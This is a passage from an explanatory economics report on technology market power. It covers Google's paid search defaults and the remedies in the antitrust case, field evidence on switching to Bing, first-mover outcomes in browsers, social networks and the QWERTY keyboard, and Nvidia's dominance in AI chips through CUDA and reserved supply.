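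Google's scale also gives it an advantage in advertising. More users attract more advertisers, and more bidders raise the price of each click. Judge Mehta put Google's advertising revenue at over $146 billion in 2021, compared with less than $12 billion for Bing in 2022. Users get little direct benefit from this, but Google can afford to pay more than anyone else to reach them.

In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, almost four times its other search-specific costs combined. Apple received the most, an estimated $20 billion in 2022, mainly for the default in its Safari browser. About half of American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered, and another 20% went through copies of Chrome, Google's own browser, that users had downloaded themselves.

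A rival that earns less per search struggles to outbid Google to be a browser's default search engine. Suppose each search in a browser earns Google 10 cents and would earn Bing 6. If Google pays the browser's developer 3.6 cents a search, Bing has to offer 60% of its revenue to match. But if 40% of users go back to Google after Bing becomes the default, Bing earns money on only 60 of every 100 searches. Those bring in $3.60, which is what Google was paying for all 100, so Bing would have to give up all its revenue to match Google's offer.

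Google said it won these deals because it had the best product, and some evidence supports this. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to switch to Bing. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default in its Firefox browser in 2014, many users changed back to Google, and Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017. But Google acted as if it also needed the defaults. Its staff estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads if it lost the Safari default.

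### What happened when Google users tried Bing

Google's share could reflect better results, habit, or a mistaken belief that Bing is bad. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested these explanations in a field experiment (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, which finds people for paid surveys. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers 1,461 people who kept it for two months. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searches on Google.

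The economists assigned the Google users at random to different groups:

- One group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and received step-by-step help to set it. Only 1.2% chose Bing.
- Another group could earn money by using Bing for 14 days, after which they chose freely. Most of them were offered $10, and 58% of these people switched. A third of those who switched kept Bing once the payments had ended.
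- A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back. Of the 81% who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months.

A control group got neither an offer nor a request to choose, and its use of the two search engines did not change.

Trying Bing made people much more likely to choose it. About 19% of the people offered $10 to use it for two weeks chose it without further payment (a third of 58%), compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying it first. In an exit survey, 66% of people who had actively chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Among existing Bing users, 14% moved to Google when asked to choose. They seem to have known what Google was like, because using it barely changed their preferences.

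Inattention explains part of what happened after the two-day offer. Of the people still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered. In the economists' model of the results, 34% of users never pay attention to the choice. The effort of changing the setting turned out to be negligible.

Many people had only a weak preference. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share among them to 31%, although even $25 raised it only to 74%. According to the model, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it and $2.99 afterwards. Because so many people are close to indifferent, even this 21-cent difference leads many of them to switch.

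The experiment supports Google's long-standing defence that competition is only a click away, but only in the narrow sense that switching takes almost no effort. Most users know too little about the alternative to have a reason to switch, and a default keeps them from finding out more. This also helps to explain why Google pays billions for a setting that almost nobody would change if asked. The payment keeps a rival from becoming the default and showing users what it can do.

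Allcott and colleagues then used their model, in which Google and Bing are the only choices, to simulate several changes to the market:

| Change | Effect on market share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs | Bing rises from 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 per person a year |
| Show a choice screen when someone installs Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Modest gain |
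| Make Bing the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Make Bing the default at first, then show a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | Almost no change |
| Give Bing Google's results and click data | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Even if users were fully informed and attentive, Google would keep about three quarters of this two-firm market, so most of its share reflects a real preference. The rest of its share depends on people never having used another search engine.

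The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. People who take paid surveys may also respond to $10 more readily than others do. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

### How much the data is worth

The last row of the table appears to conflict with Judge Mehta's view that scale in data is vital. The economists used Bing's search logs to measure how results improve as Bing gathers data on queries that were new to it. They tracked the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result. This rate rises with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each doubling of the data raises it by the same amount. They estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

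If Google's data made Bing's collection eight times as large, that would be three doublings, each adding a little over 0.4 of a percentage point. The first doubling takes as much new data as Bing already has, the second twice as much, and the third four times as much. A company that already has a lot of data therefore needs enormous amounts more for a small improvement.

Users may not react much to the improvement either. Allcott and colleagues used the browser extension to secretly reverse the order of the results on each page for some of the participants they paid to use Bing, so that the worst came first. People noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of 9 points. Google's internal tests had similarly suggested that it could make its results significantly worse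 without losing much revenue.

A paper by Tobias Klein and colleagues, *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, gives more support to the judge's view. They studied Cliqz, a small German search engine, and found that its results were about as good as Google's for popular searches but worse for rare ones. When they kept the Cliqz software the same and varied only the amount of data, its results improved with more data. The two studies are compatible because Bing has far more data than Cliqz had. If the logarithmic relationship holds for small companies, one with a hundredth of Bing's data is almost seven doublings behind Bing and has much more to gain. Data sharing might therefore do little for Microsoft and a good deal for a start-up. The economists who studied Bing call their data estimate more speculative than their other findings, so it can't settle the matter.

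### What the court ordered

The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, stop paying for defaults and share its data, under a judgment lasting up to ten years. Google proposed a three-year ban on exclusive contracts and nothing else. He chose something in between in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September, with a term of six years:

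- Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI app, Gemini. It may not require a partner to take one of these products in order to get another, or make payments depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year.
- Google may go on paying for default placement. The judge thought that a ban would almost certainly do serious harm to the companies that receive the money, and that some might be crippled.
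- Google keeps Chrome and its Android phone system, since it did not use either to impose the illegal restrictions.
- Google must share part of its index and some data on user behaviour with "qualified competitors", though not its advertising data. It must also supply them with search results and adverts, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own.

He also refused to require choice screens, because nobody had shown that they increase competition among search engines. The experiment's results are consistent with that reasoning. They also suggest a weakness in the remedies, which do not make Google's users spend time with another search engine. Rivals can now bid for a default every year, but they still earn less per search than Google. Supplying index data and search results looks more promising for small companies because it reduces the fixed cost of entry, though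 the experiment did not test this.

Google and the government could not agree on the wording of the judgment, so Judge Mehta settled it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December. To be a qualified competitor, a company must meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete. Google wanted these companies to requalify every year, arguing that some might take the data and then abandon their plans. The government called this red tape. The judge sided with Google but expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble requalifying.

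### Whether Google can carry its lead into AI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not a search company when the case against Google began. At the liability trial in 2023, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made them central to the case. Judge Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to look up on a search engine, although he did not think chatbots were close to replacing search.

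The remedies therefore also aim to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI. They cover AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. The government wanted them to cover every product that uses generative AI, including Gmail and Google Photos, but the judge thought this broader scope had too little to do with search.

Critics of Google, including the government, fear that it will do with AI assistants what it did with search. It can pay for placement, and Gemini already reaches people through Android and Apple's Siri. Google also has a search index that AI companies may need, because an assistant can't know recent facts, such as last night's football score, from its training. The assistant has to search the web and base its answer on the pages it finds, which is called grounding. The states want the appeals court to ban payments for defaults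 on phones, arguing that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

Google replies that the AI market is highly competitive, that AI companies don't need a court's help, and that more restrictions would unfairly hold Google back. This argument is fairly strong on defaults. Tens of millions of people started using a chatbot without waiting for their phone to offer one, while almost nobody in the experiment chose Bing before trying it. The critics have a better case on the search index, because an AI company without one must get search results from another company, possibly a competitor.

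The remedies may do little about this dependence. In November 2026, the technical committee overseeing them told the judge that Google could supply search results to AI companies but block their use for grounding (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). An AI company could then show people a list of Google's results but could not have its model write an answer from them.

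The remedies have also been slow to start. At a hearing on 30 October, almost a year after his final order, Judge Mehta expressed concern that preparations for sharing data and search results were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google has accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

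Both sides have appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which decided the Microsoft case in 2001. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. Its central argument is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted by the trade publication MediaPost in *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to uphold that finding but reverse the decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

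In October 2026 the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court scheduled it for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google wins, the remedies could end before any rival has made much use of them. If the government wins a ban on payments, Apple and Mozilla will lose Google's money and have to decide whether to keep Google as the default anyway.

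## Browsers and social networks: how often being first lasts

Google's win over older search engines is only one case, so it can't show how often early leaders lose. Early leaders also lost in web browsers and social networks, and marketing researchers have counted the outcomes in dozens of other markets. The leaders in all these cases are firms, and a technology can outlast the firm that introduced it, as the typewriter keyboard did.

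### Browsers

Tim Berners-Lee wrote a web browser in 1990, and a team at the University of Illinois made the web popular in 1993 with another, Mosaic. Several Mosaic programmers left to write Netscape's Navigator, which was released in December 1994 and soon had most of the market. Many people mistakenly remember Navigator as the first web browser.

| Date | Share of browser use | Who measured it |
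|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Netscape over 80%, Internet Explorer about 5% | Estimates that Microsoft executives cited in court |
| November 1997 | Netscape 55%, Internet Explorer 36% | The same |
| June 2004 | Internet Explorer about 95% | WebSideStory |
| January 2009 | Internet Explorer 65%, Firefox 27%, Chrome 1% | StatCounter |
| May 2012 | Chrome 32%, Internet Explorer 32%, Firefox 26% | StatCounter |
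| June 2025 | Chrome 68%, Safari 16%, Edge 5% | StatCounter, including phones |

These companies used different samples, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Microsoft began shipping Explorer with new Windows computers in 1995, but the early versions were poor and few people used them. Explorer's share rose quickly after version 3 in August 1996 and version 4 in autumn 1997, which reviewers considered about as good as Netscape's Navigator. Explorer was free, and few people wanted to spend an hour downloading a similar browser over a phone line. Netscape could also reach users through internet providers, but Microsoft closed off much of that route with unlawful exclusive deals.

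Explorer then lost its lead while it still came with every Windows PC. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and no successor until October 2006. Meanwhile Mozilla, a project that grew out of Netscape's published code, released Firefox, which had tabs and blocked pop-up adverts. Most users had to find and install Firefox themselves, yet it took most of the roughly 30 percentage points of market share that Explorer lost between 2004 and 2009.

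Google's Chrome, released in September 2008, ran complex websites faster and kept one crashed page from bringing down the rest. Google also advertised it on its home page, paid other software companies to offer it with their downloads, and later put it on Android phones. It is hard to say how much of Chrome's rise came from its quality and how much from this distribution. But being the default isn't enough by itself, since Microsoft's current browser, Edge, comes with Windows and had only about 13% of desktop use in mid-2025.

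The lead could change hands twice because most websites work in any browser, so users who switched lost little more than their bookmarks. But there are fewer underlying technologies than browser companies, because Edge, Opera and Samsung's browser all use Chromium, the open-source code from which Google builds Chrome.

### Social networks

Direct network effects should have protected Friendster, the first social network to become widely popular, though SixDegrees had started earlier, in 1997. Friendster opened to the public in early 2003 and had around 3 million members within months.

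Friendster's servers could not keep up with its growth. Each time a user opened a profile, the site worked out how that user was connected to the profile's owner through friends of friends, and a page could take 40 seconds to load. Many American users moved to MySpace, which launched in August 2003 and let people decorate their pages and follow bands. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005.

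Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges, then to high schools. It didn't open to everyone until September 2006. Facebook overtook MySpace worldwide in April 2008 and in the United States in May 2009, according to comScore, which measures web audiences. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

MySpace's millions of members protected it less than one might expect because people care mainly about the members they know. Suppose a student has 100 friends, 80 of them at her own college. MySpace might have 20 million members but only 15 of her friends, while a site with 5,000 members, all on her campus, might have 60 of them. The smaller site would be more useful to her. Facebook therefore only had to win over one campus at a time. It started at Harvard, where more than half of the undergraduates joined in the first month.

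People could also join Facebook without leaving MySpace. Both were free, and students could keep both accounts until their friends stopped using one. Most of Facebook's eventual users had never belonged to an older network. Facebook reached a billion monthly users in 2012, several times as many as MySpace ever had.

Facebook was harder to overtake once it had connected people to their relatives, colleagues and old classmates as well as their current friends. Newcomers could then find few groups that didn't already have a social network. Google launched a rival, Google+, in June 2011 and promoted it to users of its other products. People signed up but had little reason to stay, and Google said in 2018 that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. It closed the service to consumers the following year.

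Smartphones gave newcomers another way to enter the market. Instagram was built around the phone's camera, and WhatsApp found a user's friends through the phone's address book, so users didn't have to rebuild their contact lists. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees, and agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Nobody can know whether either would have displaced Facebook, but Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in a 2008 email that buying was better than competing.

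The Federal Trade Commission sued over these purchases in 2020. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the company, now called Meta, did not hold a monopoly, largely because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed. TikTok mostly shows people videos by strangers, so a new user can enjoy it without knowing anyone there. Facebook's network of friends therefore gives it little protection against TikTok. The judge found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends.

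### How moving first can help or hurt

Researchers were debating the value of early entry well before the web. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed what was known and tried to separate the causes of any advantage. A pioneer can gain from a technological lead, from taking scarce resources such as good locations before rivals arrive, and from customer loyalty, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

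Montgomery and Lieberman also listed four advantages of arriving late, and browsers and social networks provide examples of all of them:

- Late entrants can benefit from the pioneer's spending. Microsoft based the first Explorer on licensed Mosaic code.
- They can wait until it is clearer what works. Facebook's founders could see that slow pages were driving people away from Friendster.
- A change in technology can open a new way into the market, as the smartphone did for Instagram.
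- Incumbents may be slow to adapt. Microsoft left Explorer without a new version for five years.

Network effects protect a leader, but UCLA Anderson Review notes that they also make going first riskier, because a pioneer has to guess what users will want and may struggle to change course later.

### Counting the pioneers

In the 1980s, most studies found a large advantage for pioneers. Many used PIMS, a database in which managers reported on their own businesses, and pioneers in it had an average market share of 29%. But PIMS covered only businesses that still existed. Also, 52% of the managers said their business had been "one of the pioneers", including some whose businesses competed directly with each other.

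In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead used historical records to identify market pioneers, which they defined as the first firms to sell in a new product category. They searched hundreds of articles and books for accounts that outsiders had written as close to the events as possible. A 1960s magazine, for example, described Howard Johnson's, the pioneer in restaurant franchising, as the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Given that description, most readers today would think of McDonald's.

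They studied 50 categories and calculated results for the 36 in which they could identify the pioneer:

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

By their definition, a pioneer failed when it stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. An early leader was the firm with the largest market share when the market first grew quickly. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War.

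Survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted, explains about half the gap between this 10% and the earlier estimates of around 30%. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and had a share of zero. The other 19 averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the remaining gap to misidentified pioneers. People, including the firms' own staff, tend to remember successful firms as the first. One earlier study named Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before it.

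The study probably doesn't exaggerate how badly pioneers do. Its categories were not a random sample, but many came from lists of famous pioneers or long-lasting market leaders, which should have favoured early entrants. Early leaders are bound to look better than pioneers, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its rivals, while the pioneers include every failure. Their results are evidence that an established lead often lasts, but they don't show that a firm can get one by waiting.

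Few of the categories had strong network effects. Telephones, fax machines, video recorders, personal computers and video games arguably did, but among these the pioneer still led only in telephones. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that network effects usually keep the first entrant in the lead.

Golder and Tellis did not measure profits, and a company with a low market share can still be profitable. William Boulding and Markus Christen did measure profits in 2003 and found that being first reduces long-run profits on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Other researchers have found the opposite, and the findings depend heavily on how researchers define a market and a pioneer. Marvin Lieberman now says only that "being first is better in some circumstances".

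### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Pioneers often lose, but an early technology can also survive too long. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that this happened with the QWERTY keyboard because historical accident locked the industry into the wrong layout.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard into what became QWERTY to stop the metal bars in his typewriter from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. Americans had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters by 1880, and competitors soon sold machines that avoided the jamming problem. Some had the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70% of English words, in one row. But the first touch typists, in the late 1880s, learned on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began offering it too.

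David gave three reasons for this. First, typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Second, this made each layout cheaper to use as it spread. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. As evidence that a better layout existed, he cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s. They suggested that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days.

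In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They retold their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes the problems with the Navy's report on Dvorak. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak improved by 75%, while 18 given further practice on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

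A government study by Earle Strong in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than ten typists who practised on QWERTY. Strong's groups were small too, but he had matched them for skill. Other studies that Reason cites put the difference between the layouts at a few percent at most.

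QWERTY was also a good solution to the original problem of jamming. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes how Sholes placed letters that rarely occur together in English on neighbouring bars. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, letter pairs that could jam occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

This makes the choice of QWERTY look much less accidental, but it doesn't explain why people still use it on computers, which have no bars to jam. David's account of how training and equipment reinforced each other is still plausible, but his claim that the result was seriously inefficient is much weaker. Suppose Dvorak is 5% faster and takes 100 hours to learn. A typist would need to type for about 2,000 hours to make up the time, so many would sensibly stay with QWERTY. As in the tipping model, lock-in may protect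 a product only against slightly better rivals.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that markets rarely get stuck with a worse product. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between competing products and never saw a market stay with the worse one, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But an experiment can't easily reproduce the effect of years of training with one product.

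### When an early lead lasts

Early leads last longer when technology changes slowly. In the Golder and Tellis data, 67% of pioneers in durable goods such as dishwashers had failed, but only 28% of those in goods such as soft drinks, where technology changes less. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review. AI is changing quickly, so OpenAI will probably need more than an early start to keep its lead.

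A patent or another scarce asset can protect an early leader. Bell still led the telephone market a century later, but it first needed a patent settlement under which it paid its rival Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years. An early leader is also safer when it already serves much of the eventual market and its users would find it hard to leave together. Facebook was in that position by 2011, but Friendster and MySpace never reached it.

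Leaders usually have to keep improving their products as well. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) notes that Gillette entered the safety razor market late and overtook the pioneer, Star, partly through innovation. Gillette then stayed ahead by replacing its own successful razors with better ones.

Even when a technology lasts, the firm that introduced it may not benefit for long. The QWERTY layout has been in use for about 150 years, but it gave Remington no lasting monopoly because competitors could use the same layout on their own typewriters.

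## Nvidia: dominance in the chips that AI runs on

Nvidia, an American chip designer, has more control than Remington did, because it owns the software platform that most AI programmers have learned. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller companies compete to build the best model, but all of them use Nvidia's chips. The most concentrated part of the AI industry may therefore be chips rather than models. This section counts the firms that design AI chips.

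### What the chips do and what CUDA is

An AI model does most of its work by multiplying long lists of numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. A single layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred cores, designed to work through complicated instructions in order. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Nvidia developed its GPUs for video games, where the chip calculates the colours of millions of pixels, and the design turned out to suit AI. GPUs and other chips that do this work are called AI accelerators.

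CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use a GPU for tasks other than graphics. It includes additions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip, and many libraries of ready-made routines. Nvidia gives CUDA away but makes it only for its own chips.

Nvidia's engineers spent years tuning these libraries, so a researcher could get most of a chip's speed without knowing how the chip worked. In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, a model that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and other researchers copied the approach. Programmers then wrote frameworks such as PyTorch. A researcher can describe a model in a few lines, and the framework calls Nvidia's libraries.

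Students learned on Nvidia's chips, so employers could hire people who already knew how to fix a slow CUDA program. Companies also ran their code on thousands of GPUs and gradually fixed its bugs. Each new user gave programmers another reason to write for CUDA first. This is an indirect network effect, like the applications barrier that protected Windows.

### What a buyer has to redo

A company that moves to another chip can keep much of its code. Amazon says that PyTorch and similar tools run "without modification" on its Trainium chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Most of the work lies in the parts that engineers wrote for a particular chip:

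- They have to rewrite their kernels, the small programs that speed up one operation on the GPU. AMD, which also makes GPUs, offers a tool called HIPIFY that translates some CUDA code for its own platform, ROCm, but AMD warns that the two platforms' tools are not directly interchangeable.
- They have to divide the model among the chips again, because the new ones have different amounts of memory and different connections.
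- They have to check the results. Chips can round numbers differently, and small errors may build up over weeks of training.
- They have to tune the new code for speed and learn how the new machines fail.

Most of the cost of moving off CUDA is fixed. If the move costs $20 million and makes computing 20% cheaper, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves $2 billion a year and recovers the cost in a few days. One that spends $10 million a year saves $2 million and needs ten years. CUDA therefore locks in small customers more than large ones, and a few very large customers account for much of Nvidia's business. Those customers can rewrite their own software, whereas no Windows customer could rewrite the applications that ran on it.

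### Chips, networks and reserved factories

Customers buy from Nvidia for the quality of its chips as well as for CUDA. Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, said that Nvidia's advanced GPUs "still have no real substitute in the market". In a report, Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan describes a closer contest in inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. AMD came out ahead of Nvidia in one comparison that accounted for memory and communication between chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*.

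Networking matters because developers split a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange results. If the chips calculate for 100 milliseconds and then wait 50 for data, they sit idle a third of the time. Nvidia sells the networking equipment as well as the chips. Its rivals now sell linked systems too. AMD's Helios connects 72 GPUs, and a pod of Google's Ironwood connects 9,216 chips.

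Nvidia has also reserved a large amount of its suppliers' output. Its commitments for supply and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A rival with a better chip and perfect software could still be unable to get enough memory to build the chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its competitors, so AI chips have fewer independent sources than designers.

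This shortage makes it hard to tell how much of Nvidia's share is due to CUDA. When customers can't get all the chips they want, market shares partly reflect which chip companies reserved factory capacity. AMD's small share could be due to its software, its supply or both. Google's chips are better evidence of how much CUDA matters. Google built its own software for them and uses them on an enormous scale, so a company with enough engineers can evidently do without CUDA.

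### How large Nvidia's share is

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so goods sold for $100 cost it about $25 to supply, before research and other overheads. Net income was $65.3 billion. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

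The research group Epoch AI estimates shares by computing power. Its figures for April to June 2026, as reported by Hindustan Times, are:

| Designer | Share of computing power shipped | Who uses the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Buyers worldwide, within US export rules |
| Google | 25.4% | Google, its cloud customers and some outside buyers |
| Amazon | 4.6% | Amazon and its cloud customers |
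| AMD | 4.1% | Buyers worldwide, within US export rules |
| Huawei | 3.2% | Mostly Chinese companies |

These shares give an HHI of about 4,600. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a popular older GPU, using the maximum speed the chip's designer states for 8-bit arithmetic. The estimates cover only these five designers, and the true figure for most chips could be about 1.5 times higher or lower.

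The table includes chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres. Without those two companies, Nvidia's share is about 90% and the HHI is above 8,000. This is a rough measure of the open market, where any company can buy a chip and install it. The New York Times has estimated that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in big AI projects.

Nvidia's share is lower when counted by number of chips, since each of its chips does a lot of computing. The research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million accelerators in 2027, up from 15.8 million in 2026, with Nvidia's share falling to 33.1%, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. The forecast implies that Nvidia's share in 2026 is about 49%. Nvidia would still ship 11.7% more chips in 2027 than in 2026, so its share would fall only because other companies' shipments are growing faster.

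### The rivals

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google designs them only for machine learning, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and for years it used them itself or rented them out through its cloud. In 2026 it began selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. DIGITIMES expects TPU shipments to grow by 134% in 2027, to more than 8 million, with Anthropic and Meta among the buyers. A DIGITIMES analyst told the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that Google is ahead of other cloud companies because it orders enough to reserve manufacturing capacity in Taiwan. Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which also includes other companies' designs, was $16.7 billion in the three months to August 2026.

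Amazon's Trainium is on a much smaller scale at present, though DIGITIMES expects shipments of more than 3 million chips in 2027. Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium figures than in its figures for any other chip. AMD is the closest substitute for Nvidia because it sells general-purpose GPUs to anyone. It took in a record $8.5 billion from data centres in the three months to September, 97% more than a year earlier, but this includes ordinary server processors.

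Huawei owes much of its position to American export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and have forced Chinese companies to find other suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia still had 34% of the Chinese market by number of chips, but its shipments had fallen 44% in a year and Huawei's share had reached 28%, according to Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had also stopped shipping the H200, an older chip it had a licence to sell there (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026)).

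Chinese companies have also gained access to Nvidia's chips through smuggling, data centres built abroad and computing power rented in other countries. DIGITIMES estimates that 15% to 25% of Nvidia's data centre business depends on Chinese demand once these routes are included. New American rules require licences for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and make data centres report who rents their computing power. If the rules work, they will probably push more Chinese companies towards Huawei. But American controls also restrict Huawei's access to advanced manufacturing, so it may dominate in China without becoming much of a threat to Nvidia elsewhere.

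### AI that rewrites code for other chips

AI could weaken CUDA's hold by doing the work of moving to another chip. One AI developer cited in JPMorgan's report said that newer AI models did the engineering needed to get a model running on AMD's GPUs in three days, when a year earlier it had taken six to 12 months. If AI cut the moving cost in the earlier example from $20 million to $1 million, the company, which spends $10 million a year on computing, would recover that cost in six months instead of ten years.

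This is one developer's account, and running a finished model is easier than training a new one on thousands of chips. Wu still calls moving away from Nvidia slow and costly. But CUDA's advantage is largely code, and AI is getting better at writing code quickly. Nvidia's reserved memory and factory capacity look more durable, at least while chips are scarce.

The largest customers already seem to be spreading their orders. Nvidia's share of agreements for future computing power with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to the JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit. But these developers are only part of the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025.

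Nvidia's sales to the biggest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips, grew by 71% in the year to October 2026. Sales to its other data centre customers grew by 195%. The difference could mean that smaller customers find it harder to leave, or only that many of them are new to AI.

### What Nvidia means for the number of model makers

Nvidia's prices raise the cost of training a model, and a higher fixed cost leaves room for fewer firms. At its current margin, chips that sell for $10 billion cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion to supply. If competition brought the margin down to 50%, the same chips would sell for about $5 billion. Google avoids much of this markup by designing its own chips, though it pays for the design work and Broadcom's profit. Expensive GPUs therefore hurt independent laboratories more than they hurt Google.

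Nvidia can also influence who gets chips when there aren't enough. A laboratory that waits six months for its order may release its model after a competitor has taken its customers. The U.S. Department of Justice has looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. (Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers in 2025.)

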